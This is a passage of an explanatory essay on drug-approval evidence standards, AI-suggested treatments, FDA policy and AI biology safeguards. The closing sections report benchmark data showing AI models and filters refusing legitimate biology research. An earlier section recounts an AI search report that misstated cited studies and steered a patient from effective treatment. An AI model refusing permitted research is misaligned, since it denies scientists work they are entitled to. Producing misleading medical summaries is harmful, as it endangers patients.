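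Few of the women who wanted high-dose chemotherapy and a transplant for breast cancer joined a trial, because they might have been assigned to ordinary chemotherapy, so answers came slowly. In a trial of women whose cancer had spread, published in 2000, 32% of those who had a transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on standard treatment. Another trial tested the highest doses in women at high risk of a relapse. Five-year survival was 71% with or without the highest doses, which killed 33 of the roughly 390 women who received them. One South African study reported a large benefit, but investigators found in 2000 that its author had falsified the results.

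Some women in that second trial might have been cured by standard treatment, so they had a lot to lose. If most women had entered trials from the start, doctors could have had the answer years earlier and spared thousands of others a gruelling procedure.

### When AI suggests the treatment

AI can now propose treatments for patients whose doctors have run out of ideas. The best documented successes involve drugs already on the market. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) describes a man with Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. Several treatments had failed, and he was about to enter hospice care. University of Pennsylvania researchers used machine learning to rank about 4,000 existing medicines, and the arthritis drug adalimumab came first. Their laboratory tests showed that the protein adalimumab blocks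 was unusually active in the sickest patients. His doctor in Vancouver tried the drug, and by February 2025 he had been in remission for almost two years.

Another patient, Joseph Coates, had a rare blood disorder called POEMS syndrome and expected to die. An AI model proposed a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. According to Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*, he became well enough for a stem cell transplant and is also in remission.

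Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any disease, so neither man needed expanded access or a drug company's consent. Doctors already knew the common side effects, as they did with baricitinib for Covid-19.

It is much less clear how often such suggestions work. David Fajgenbaum, who helped both patients, co-founded Every Cure, a charity that uses AI to look for new uses of old drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, as of early 2025, the charity's successes had all been in individual patients. If 200 dying patients each tried the drug that an AI ranked highest and ten recovered, newspapers would probably report on the ten, and readers would think the method works far better than it does. Fajgenbaum's team planned to test a different repurposed drug for Castleman disease in a proper trial, which would show much more reliably how well it works.

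Treatments made for a single person are harder still to judge. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave KJ Muldoon, a baby with a life-threatening liver disorder, a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his own mutation. They had made it in about six months, and the FDA gave permission within a week. He improved and needed less of his other medicine. No one else will take exactly that treatment, so it can never be tested in an ordinary trial, though researchers can compare results from similar treatments for other mutations.

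Wealthy patients can go further in seeking experimental treatment. Sid Sijbrandij, who founded the software company GitLab, had a bone cancer in his spine. In The Cancer Letter's *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026), he describes getting an experimental drug through expanded access. The FDA acted quickly, though people had told him it would be too slow. The drug's maker also agreed readily, since he was its largest investor and a friend of its chief executive. After the cancer returned, he arranged his own programme of personalised treatment, including an mRNA vaccine, and he has had no measurable disease for more than a year. He calls it a case of one, and he also had surgery, radiation and ordinary chemotherapy, so it is hard to say how much any one treatment helped.

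AI will probably give many more patients a plausible treatment to ask for. If the treatment is an unapproved drug, they will still need a company to supply it. Patients will also learn little from one another unless doctors record every attempt, including the failures. Right to try has done badly on this. The FDA has not used results from right-to-try patients in deciding whether to approve any of the 21 drugs.

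Some patients now search for treatments themselves. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes free programs, many built by people without medical training, that look for trials or rank drugs against a tumour's genes. The FDA has cleared none of them. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, gave ChatGPT his scans and biopsy report after his doctor advised him to wait. ChatGPT answered that the biopsy had missed the suspicious spot, and he does have prostate cancer. Peter Yang, who built one of the programs while caring for his mother, expected AI to help most with research, but it helped most with bureaucracy, such as finding out which department to call about a referral. This help is worth having even if AI never finds a new drug, because a patient who wastes a month on paperwork may become too ill for a trial.

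AI can also lead a patient away from a treatment that works. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had a slow-growing leukaemia. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. Ben Riley's *The role of AI in the death of my father* says the recommended drugs have proved remarkably effective at extending life and reducing suffering. But Joe Riley had become convinced that his cancer had turned into a rarer, more aggressive form, and that the drugs would make it worse. His oncologist saw no sign of such a change in his blood tests or scans.

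Riley relied on a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. He knew that AI makes mistakes and tried to check the papers the report cited. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Riley's son Ben sent the report to two of the researchers it cited. Both replied within hours and urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. One did not recognise the summary of his own work and thought some of the percentages were invented.

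Ben Riley thinks AI probably hastened the decline of his father, Joe, but does not think it killed him. Joe had distrusted doctors for decades and might have refused treatment even without AI. He finally agreed to treatment when his health began to fail, but by then he was too frail to take more than a few infusions. He died in December 2025.

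## How much evidence should be required when the disease is fatal?

A patient who tries an untested drug takes most of the risk alone. When a regulator approves a drug, thousands of people may take it, so the regulator needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. Under the FDA's usual rule, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. The limit is the same for mild anaemia and pancreatic cancer, although only about 1% of people with the most advanced pancreatic cancer live for five years.

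Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, and two colleagues calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm. For pancreatic cancer, it is about ten times the current limit. The result depends heavily on what share of the drugs that enter trials work, and AI might raise or lower that share.

### Setting the limit by counting harm

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) counts the harm from false approvals, from false rejections, and from the trial itself, when some patients take a drug that doesn't work or most patients wait for one that does.

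Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) wrote out the sum in a working paper with the same title. Suppose that *N* people have the disease, that each of the trial's two groups has *n* patients, and that the drug is as likely to work as not. Then:

*expected harm = ½ × h × (n + aN) + ½ × s × N × (b + 0.00004n)*

Here *a* is the false-approval rate, the chance that a useless drug passes, and *b* is the false-rejection rate, the chance that a good drug fails. The harm a useless drug does to each person who takes it is *h*, and the severity of the disease is *s*. The last term accounts for the harm of delaying a good drug while the trial runs. With 1,000 patients per group, that delay does 4% of the harm that rejecting the drug would do.

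The values of *h* and *s* come from a study of illness and death in the United States in 2010. Severity runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, and the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on average. So for each patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one.

The researchers then looked for the trial size and the limit that make expected harm as small as possible. In the published version, the best limit is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The working paper has single figures for 25 diseases, including these:

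| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Brain and nervous system cancers | 0.30 | 1,524 | 9.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% |
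| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

By this reckoning the FDA is too strict about the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax about some that patients usually survive.

A looser limit also saves time because trials need fewer patients. Under the looser limit, a trial with 1,027 pancreatic cancer patients per group would pass 98.8% of good drugs. To pass as many while keeping the limit at 2.5%, a company would need about 2,260 patients per group, and people would die while it recruited the extra patients.

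The severity scores are averages over everyone with a disease. Breast cancer scores low because most women survive it, but a woman whose cancer has spread to her liver is in a position closer to that of a pancreatic cancer patient. Montazerhodjat and Lo had no data for smaller groups like this. Other models produce different limits. In one described by UCLA Anderson Review, the recommended limit for HIV drugs is 6.3%, more than twice the figure in the table.

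IPF, the retired teacher's disease, is not among the 25. If about 15% of patients die each year and the illness reduces survivors' health by a fifth, its severity is about 0.30, and the same formulas give a best limit of about 9%. In rentosertib's small trial, chance alone would have produced a gap as large as the one between the best dose and placebo about 4% of the time. That result meets the 9% limit but not the stricter one normally used.

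Approving the drug on that result would still be a mistake. The trial tested three doses, and the chance that at least one of three useless doses would look that good is closer to 10%. The 9% limit is also meant for a trial with well over a thousand patients per group, and rentosertib's trial had 18 per group.

### A hundred drugs

Suppose 100 drugs enter trials and 20 of them work. Regulators limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, and the trials have 80% power, meaning a good drug has an 80% chance of passing. Regulators then approve 16 good drugs and 2 useless ones. If they raise the limit to 25% and keep the trials the same size, power rises to about 98%, and they approve nearly all the good drugs but also 20 useless ones.

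Which rule is better depends on how much good a working drug does compared with the harm from a useless one. In the table, each useless drug does 1 unit of harm.

| Limit | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Net benefit if a good drug is worth 10 | Net benefit if a good drug is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 16 | 2 | 158 | 30 |
| 14% | 19 | 11 | 180 | 27 |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 177 | 19 |

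The two rules do equally well when a good drug is worth about 5. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a good drug might well be worth 10, so the loose rule does better. For a disease that patients can already manage, a new drug might be worth 2, so the strict rule does much better. The best limit for the fatal disease is about 14%, between the two rules, because raising it the last few points to the loose rule's limit would let in many more useless drugs and hardly any more good ones.

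In the example, the strict rule has a false-approval rate of 2.5%, but 2 of the 18 drugs it approves (11%) are useless. Under the loose rule, half of the approved drugs are useless. Patients and doctors care about the share of approved drugs that are useless, and *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) proposes that trials control something close to it, the probability that a drug declared effective does not work.

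The best limit depends heavily on the share of drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half do, which gives a best limit of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. They report that it would rise to 51.2% if 60% worked. If only 20% worked, as in the example, their formulas would give about 7%. Doubling the harm from side effects, which is plausible for cancer drugs, would lower the limit from 27.9% to about 13%.

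In smaller trials, the assumption that half of drugs work can decide approval almost by itself. If regulators used the formula for a pancreatic cancer trial with about 315 patients per group, the average for phase 3, they would approve about three-quarters of useless drugs. They would even approve a drug whose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. This happens because the model assumes that a working drug has a small effect: a typical patient who takes it does better than about 55% of those who don't. A trial of this size can hardly detect that effect, so the even odds and the ten-to-one stakes outweigh the result. A company could therefore get most useless drugs approved by running trials too small to show whether they work.

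The calculation gives a good reason to treat fatal diseases differently, but not much reason to trust a particular figure such as 27.9%. A limit between 5% and 15% is easier to defend, as long as the trials are large and randomised.

### How companies, insurers and doctors would react

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps behaving as they do now, but drug companies probably would not. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies how approval rules affect which drugs companies choose to test, and puts the cost of a phase 3 trial at $200 million. At a limit of 2.5%, a company testing a drug it believes to be useless would need approval to bring in $8 billion to break even, because 2.5% of $8 billion is $200 million. At 25%, it would need $800 million. At the price Amylyx charged for its failed ALS drug, 5,000 patients would bring in nearly that much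 in a year.

If a looser limit draws more useless drugs into trials, a smaller share of the drugs tested will work, and the best limit will be stricter. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen its limit only for less lucrative drugs, where testing a drug that is unlikely to work would be unprofitable. That would suit some rare diseases but would be harder to apply to common cancers, where a successful drug can earn billions.

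Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?*, object that the benefits of approved cancer drugs are already far less certain than a 2.5% limit suggests. They were responding to a related paper by Lo's group, which proposed a standard that would have let pancreatic cancer drugs pass on much weaker results. They point out that about a third of cancer drugs won approval without any comparison group. Two-thirds relied on a surrogate endpoint, and for 45% of the surrogates the FDA used, no study had checked whether they correlated with longer survival. Some companies compared their drug with a treatment that doctors had mostly abandoned. In 71 approvals for solid tumours, the median gain in survival was 2.1 months. Trial patients were also younger and healthier than most people with cancer, so a small benefit could disappear in ordinary practice.

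Kemp and Prasad conclude that the statistical limit is the only safeguard that has stayed constant and that loosening it would be a mistake. Their evidence is strong, but it also supports a different reform. If weak comparisons and poor surrogates lead to the approval of more useless drugs than chance does, regulators could require randomised trials that measure survival and, in return, accept a looser statistical limit for the deadliest diseases. Lo's calculation already assumes good trials of this kind.

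The model also leaves out money. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its expert committee had found no compelling evidence that the drug worked. Larson (2025) recalls in *Should Slowing Senescence Be Regarded as a Legitimate Enterprise of Health Care?* that premiums for Medicare's cover of doctors' services rose 14.5% as the programme prepared to pay for the drug. The manufacturer later abandoned it. Larson, a doctor who has studied dementia for decades, thinks money spent on drugs like this would do more good spent on prevention, such as controlling blood pressure.

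A regulator could answer that approving a drug does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, for example, decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in trials. But if insurers won't cover a drug, only patients who can afford it will get it, so dying people without savings would gain little from the looser rule.

Doctors can now treat approval as a sign that a drug probably works. If half of the new drugs approved for a disease were useless, doctors would have to judge each one for themselves, and patients might stop trusting approval even where the evidence was good. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving drugs approved on weaker evidence a separate kind of licence and stating on the label how likely the drug is to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention proposals of this kind, under which a drug starts with a limited group of patients and reaches more people as evidence comes in.

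Any such scheme depends on getting useless drugs off the market, and the record on accelerated approval shows that this can take years. The calculation treats false approvals and false rejections as permanent. If regulators could withdraw a useless drug within two years, false approvals would do less harm and the best limit would be looser. But false rejections are not always permanent either. A company whose promising drug narrowly fails can run another trial if it has the money, and patients then get the drug years late instead of never.

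Lo told Pharmalot that "desperate patients" see these risks differently from regulators. That is surely true, and it is a good reason to consider severity, but a regulator can't learn from it how many useless drugs those patients would be willing to take before finding a good one.

### If AI supplies more candidates

AI may soon send many more drugs into trials. If the number rises from 100 to 300 and 20% still work, every figure in the example triples, and the choice between the strict and loose rules stays the same. A change in the share of drugs that work could change that choice.

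| Share of 300 drugs that work | Limit | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Net benefit if a good drug is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 12 | 7 | 113 |
| 5% | 25% | 15 | 71 | 76 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 48 | 6 | 474 |
| 20% | 25% | 59 | 60 | 530 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 96 | 5 | 956 |
| 40% | 25% | 118 | 45 | 1,135 |

If AI makes it easy to design plausible molecules but no easier to choose the right target, the share that works could fall to 5%. The strict rule would then be better even for a fatal disease, unless a good drug were worth more than about 23. If AI instead doubled the share to 40%, the loose rule would be better whenever a good drug was worth about 2 or more, which covers many diseases that are not fatal.

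So far, AI-found drugs have passed phase 2 about as often as other drugs, which is no reason to change the rule in either direction. Regulators could track how drugs found in a particular way turn out, and loosen or tighten the limit for later ones based on those results. A company's own estimate of its chances would be a poor substitute, since every company has an interest in making it high.

A larger supply of drug candidates also makes it harder to recruit enough patients for trials. Three hundred trials with two groups of 1,000 patients each would need 600,000 volunteers, and a disease such as pancreatic cancer has far fewer patients than that. Companies would have to test several drugs against one shared placebo group or drop the weaker candidates sooner.

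### One trial instead of two

The FDA has already loosened its general rule, which for decades was that a drug normally needed two successful trials for approval. Since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with other supporting evidence, and it has often done so for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced that one trial would be the default for all new drugs. Prasad had argued against loosening standards in 2017.

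About half of the drugs approved in 2025 already had only one supporting phase 3 trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), a law firm's guide to the FDA's changes. Until now, a company had to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough. Under the new policy, FDA reviewers have to justify asking for a second.

Statistically, this is a large change. A useless drug has one chance in 40 of passing a single trial at the 2.5% limit, and one in 1,600 of passing two. But good drugs can also fail by bad luck, and a second trial gives them another chance to fail. In the hundred-drug example, requiring two trials with 80% power each would let through about 13 good drugs and almost no useless ones, while requiring one would let through about 16 good drugs and 2 useless ones. Requiring one trial gives the better result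 even if approving a useless drug does as much harm as approving a good one does good, and it saves the time and cost of a second trial.

That calculation accounts only for chance, but a second trial also guards against other errors in the first. The researchers may have chosen unusual patients or a weak comparison, or even made up results, as the South African researcher did in the breast cancer transplant study. Makary and Prasad answer that the FDA will examine the quality of the one trial more closely, including its control group and main outcome. They would still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or when the trial measured only a surrogate. Prasad had complained about many of the same weaknesses in 2017, so the two positions are closer than they look, but dropping the second trial still reduces the evidence.

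Makary and Prasad also argued that with a real breakthrough "you can see the effect from space". This is true of the leukaemia pill imatinib. Few drugs have such an obvious effect, and a second trial is most useful for those that don't.

The law still requires "confirmatory evidence" alongside a single trial. In their article, Makary and Prasad mentioned animal studies, knowledge of how the drug works and results in a related disease, but did not explain how much evidence would be enough. Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior FDA official, repeated that the policy covers any product with a well-designed trial, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation. Makary has since left as commissioner, and Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner by August 2026.

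For the teacher with IPF, the policy could help a little. Insilico's phase 3 trial in China might in principle serve as the one trial. But Makary and Prasad also want trial patients to get care that matches American standards, so the company would have to show that its patients in China did.

### Using what doctors already know

Regulators can also ask for less new evidence by using Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis starts from an estimate of how likely the drug is to work, based on earlier trials or similar drugs, and updates it with the new results, whereas a conventional analysis treats each trial as if nothing were known beforehand.

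Suppose a drug passes a trial with a 2.5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The chance that it works is 63% if one in twenty similar drugs tested works, 89% if one in five does, and 97% if half do. A regulator that wanted to be 90% sure would therefore need a stricter trial for a drug with poor prospects and could accept a smaller one for a drug with good prospects.

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials. Regulators had usually accepted such trials only if their false-approval rate stayed below the conventional limit, which removes much of the advantage of Bayesian methods. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the draft still favours that limit in some settings, but allows exceptions if the FDA and the company agree on them beforehand. The company must then show how the design would perform in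 many situations, including ones where the drug does nothing.

This is the closest the FDA has come to the kind of calculation Lo proposes. The danger is that a company could persuade officials to start with a high estimate of its drug's chance of working, which would make a weak trial result look strong. Earlier trial results are a much safer basis for that estimate than a theory about the disease or an AI's prediction, because outsiders can check the results.

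### Treatments for very few patients

Some fatal diseases affect so few people that no company could run an ordinary trial. In September 2025 the FDA introduced a process for telling companies early on what evidence it will accept for drugs against rare genetic diseases. To qualify, a disease should generally affect fewer than 1,000 Americans, stem mainly from an inborn genetic defect, and progress fast enough to cause serious disability or death. Clinical Trials Arena reports that there must also be no alternative treatment. One trial may be enough, even without a comparison group, if other evidence supports its results.

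The gene-editing treatment that doctors made for KJ Muldoon, the baby with a liver disorder, prompted the FDA to propose a route to market for treatments that can't be tested in a randomised trial. BioSpace reports that Makary and Prasad cited his case when they called for such a route. The FDA issued draft guidance on it, under the name "plausible mechanism framework", on 23 February 2026.

Under the draft, a company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and aim its treatment at that abnormality or its direct effects. It also needs good records of how the disease develops in untreated patients, so that officials can tell whether an improvement came from the treatment. Then it has to confirm that the treatment hit its target and that patients got better. The FDA may approve a treatment based on its first trial in people, though it expects companies to keep collecting safety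 data afterwards, and sometimes data on whether the benefit lasts.

Bloomberg Government's *FDA Unveils New Framework to Speed Ultra-Rare Drug Approvals* (2026) describes the framework as a way to bypass some trial requirements. The FDA says that the legal standard has not changed and that the framework is a different way of meeting it.

The approach suits diseases with a single known cause and a predictable course. If every untreated baby with a certain mutation dies before the age of two, and three treated babies are thriving at four, a placebo group is unnecessary. The approach suits ALS much less, because ALS progresses so unevenly. IPF would not qualify at all, because its cause is unknown and it affects too many people for a company to say that a trial is impossible.

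A company would also have little use for a treatment for one mutation if every small variation needed its own approval. The draft lets a company cover several mutations in the same gene with one application if the correction works in the same way, and add others later. In October 2026 the FDA proposed further rules for therapies that benefit different groups of patients with the same disease, according to *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026). AI could help design a new version for each mutation, a task for which chemists and biologists already use software.

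Patients' groups have complained that the FDA's flexibility is hard to predict. In April 2026 the CLL Society (2026), which represents people with a type of leukaemia, petitioned the agency for formal rules because officials were mostly deciding case by case. On 14 October the FDA (2026) announced an initiative to build a single framework for rare diseases, and it held a public meeting about the initiative two weeks later. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the initiative could make approval less of a "guessing game" for investors.

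Predictable approval rules could matter as much as lenient ones. A company that does not know what evidence the FDA will accept may never start work on a disease with 500 patients. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), Diamantas wrote that the agency had approved 28 new treatments for rare diseases in a year, but nearly 95% of patients with such diseases still had no approved treatment. For most of them, somebody has to develop a drug before any change in the approval rules can help.

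### Evidence produced by AI

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA explained how it would judge AI models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug. The company first states what question it is using the model to answer and how it will use the answer. It then rates the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a mistake would be. The FDA wants more proof that the model is reliable when the risk is higher.

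One example in the guidance is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every patient stayed under observation after a dose. The company developing the drug now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk patients who can go home. A patient wrongly classified as low-risk could die, so the company would need very good evidence that the model works.

The guidance does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs. Insilico has to prove to the FDA that rentosertib helps patients, as it would if a chemist had found the molecule, but it does not have to prove that its software chose the right target. This is sensible, because a trial tests the drug however the company found it.

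European regulators have moved in a similar direction. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted evidence from an AI tool for the first time. The tool helps pathologists judge liver damage in biopsies during trials, and a pathologist still checks each result. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published shared principles for using AI in drug development.

The EU's version of accelerated approval is called conditional authorisation. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on incomplete evidence, but the company has to renew the licence every year. Officials can use each renewal to ask for the missing results, which helps prevent drugs from staying on the market unproven. For diseases so rare that full evidence will never exist, the EU can grant approval under "exceptional circumstances".

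Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set out plans in November 2025 for separate rules on rare diseases that would allow earlier approval on limited evidence, followed by close monitoring. Under new British clinical trial rules that took effect in April 2026, companies make a single application to the regulator and an ethics committee, which saves time without weakening the evidence.

### Amodei's proposals for drug approval

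Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants regulators to prepare for much bigger changes. In his June 2026 essay, which also proposes compulsory testing of frontier AI, he predicts that AI will produce many more drugs, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and that they will "jam or overload" the approval system unless it is reformed. He wants agencies to decide now what proof they would need to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work. He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval.

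This fits Lo's calculation, under which regulators should demand less evidence if AI raises the share of drugs that work, and otherwise leave the rules alone or tighten them. Amodei makes his case conditional on his predictions and says he does not want "a crop of snake-oil drugs". The most useful part of the plan is the request to set standards in advance, which would do no harm if the predictions were wrong.

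Amodei acknowledges that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials and can already qualify for faster approval, so a cure for pancreatic cancer would not need a lower standard of evidence. Looser rules would mostly help drugs with moderate effects, which are the hardest to distinguish from useless ones.

Amodei suggests using AI to predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need not test it in several animal species. Javorsky, otherwise a critic of Amodei's forecasts, agrees that AI is good at this. It will be less reliable for the entirely new types of treatment that Amodei also expects, because it will have no older examples to learn from. In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would phase out animal testing for some drugs, starting with antibodies. Reducing animal testing would save some months in the laboratory, but none of the years that drugs spend in human trials.

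In a trial with a synthetic control arm, researchers would use AI and the records of earlier patients to predict how the participants would have done without the drug, instead of giving some of them a placebo. Everyone in the trial could then have the drug, and a company would need only about half as many volunteers. This is very attractive to people with a terminal illness.

Comparing trial volunteers with past records can mislead, because people who join trials differ from those who don't. Suppose 15% of IPF patients in the records die each year, but trial volunteers are fitter and only 10% of them would die without the drug. A drug that did nothing would then seem to prevent a third of deaths. AI can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and lung capacity, but not for unrecorded ones. Kemp and Prasad warn that trials without a proper comparison group tend to exaggerate how many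 tumours shrink. In their 2026 article, Makary and Prasad also treated a trial as more credible if its control group came from the same period rather than from historical data. A reasonable compromise would be a trial with a small placebo group, supplemented by past records. If the placebo patients do much better than the AI predicted, researchers will know not to trust the prediction.

Amodei also wants AI to help develop surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells. A good surrogate can save years, but Larson's account of Alzheimer's disease shows how a bad one misleads people. Several new drugs clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and researchers long hoped that clearing it would protect memory. But the benefits have been so small that most patients and families cannot notice them, and the side effects include falls, strokes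 and occasionally death. Larson points out that most older people with the disease also have other kinds of brain damage, which these drugs do not treat.

AI could search large collections of patient data for a better measurement than amyloid. But even if a measurement tracks decline, changing it with a drug may not help patients. To find out, researchers need trials of drugs that clearly worked, so they can check whether patients whose measurement improved also did better. HIV researchers had such drugs by the late 1990s, and could confirm that patients with less virus in their blood lived longer. Dementia researchers have hardly any such drugs. They will therefore probably have to test the first really effective one slowly, by showing that patients keep their memories for longer, and only later drugs could be judged by the measurement instead.

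## Do safeguards against the misuse of AI slow medical research?

Evidence rules delay drugs that have already been found, whereas safeguards on AI models can slow the search for new ones if they block researchers along with would-be attackers. Safeguards often do block researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology, and later versions still blocked some drug design work. Nobody has measured whether this will delay any treatment for patients.

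### Where medicines and weapons overlap

Some medical research requires scientists to work with dangerous materials. To make a live vaccine, they have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why it is hard to tell researchers from attackers by their questions.

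Gene therapy is a harder case. Doctors often use adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which are not known to cause disease, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Companies alter the virus's outer shell to make it a better carrier, but many alterations stop the shell from forming. Anthropic asked its Mythos models to predict the effects of such changes in a set of unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The models did better than AI built specially for proteins, although nobody had trained them for the task. That skill could help treat inherited diseases, but Anthropic fears it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

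### What developers do

Most companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block risky questions and answers. When a classifier blocks a question to Anthropic's Fable 5, the company's less capable model Opus answers it instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters removed, and only users Anthropic has vetted can use it.

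Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model of DNA called Evo 2, it excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. A laboratory that studies a faulty human gene loses little from this, but a vaccine designer may find the model nearly useless. The developer can't lift this restriction for a scientist it trusts, as it could with a filter, because the model was never trained on the missing data.

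### How often the safeguards stop legitimate work

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it. They gave each combination 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks they had written to look like research but conceal a hazard. They ran each task three times.

Refusal rates on the legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. One of these tasks was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a possible first step toward an antivenom. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the task before the model started work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model declined another 4%.

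Refusal rates on the hazardous tasks ranged from 1% to 62%, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more legitimate ones, which suggests that the filters were reacting to the general subject rather than the danger. This caution may therefore be harming patients while providing less protection than it should. But the hazards were deliberately hard to spot, and the test does not show how well filters handle someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

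The 74% is not the refusal rate for biology in general, because the legitimate tasks often involved germs or toxins. Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal system might refuse some of these tasks. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists and would gain from looser filters.

*BioTIER* (2026), another test, found a milder conflict. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the highest share of dangerous requests, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the requests it should have answered. Many other models answered over 20 percentage points more of those. Most of Sonnet's mistakes were on questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, and it seldom refused plainly harmless ones.

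Even a low refusal rate can disrupt a long analysis. If a filter stopped 5% of steps at random, only about 36% of 20-step analyses would finish without interruption.

Fable 5 was much stricter at first. Anthropic said the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers all users, most of whom don't ask about biology. Vals AI, a company that tests models, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Falling back on Opus only partly helped biologists, because Opus could refuse them too. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, Opus models refused more legitimate tasks than any others.

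Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 silently switched to another model inside Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an OpenAI customer described more than a year of refusals on routine biology. The customer thought the filters did most harm in Brazil and other countries where scientists already have less equipment and software.

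Complaints like these come from annoyed users, and satisfied users rarely post. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also reports from interviews with experts that safeguards often restrict well-meant use. NTI works to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much safeguards get in the way. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

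### What changed after the complaints

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter with more detailed rules about what is harmless. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 then switched to Opus for biology about 85% less often. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

Scientists gained much less. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Molecular design includes a lot of work unrelated to germs. A chemist's request for Fable's help with another drug like rentosertib would also have gone to Opus.

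By September, Anthropic was describing biology as one of the areas where its filters raised the fewest false alarms. This is partly because the company counts a false alarm only when a filter blocks something it was not meant to block, and the filters are meant to block professional drug development. Anthropic also charges customers for biology questions that the filter stops before the model answers, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

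Anthropic has since given vetted scientists more access. In August it enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists, which it developed with the US government. In November it opened a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to researchers who pass its checks.

How much a scientist loses by using Opus instead of Mythos depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. On a broader test of scientific research the gap was much wider, 75.3% to 58.7%. So a laboratory designing proteins might do nearly as well with Opus as with Mythos if the safeguards were off, and the safeguards could matter more to it than the difference between the models.

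### How serious is the danger?

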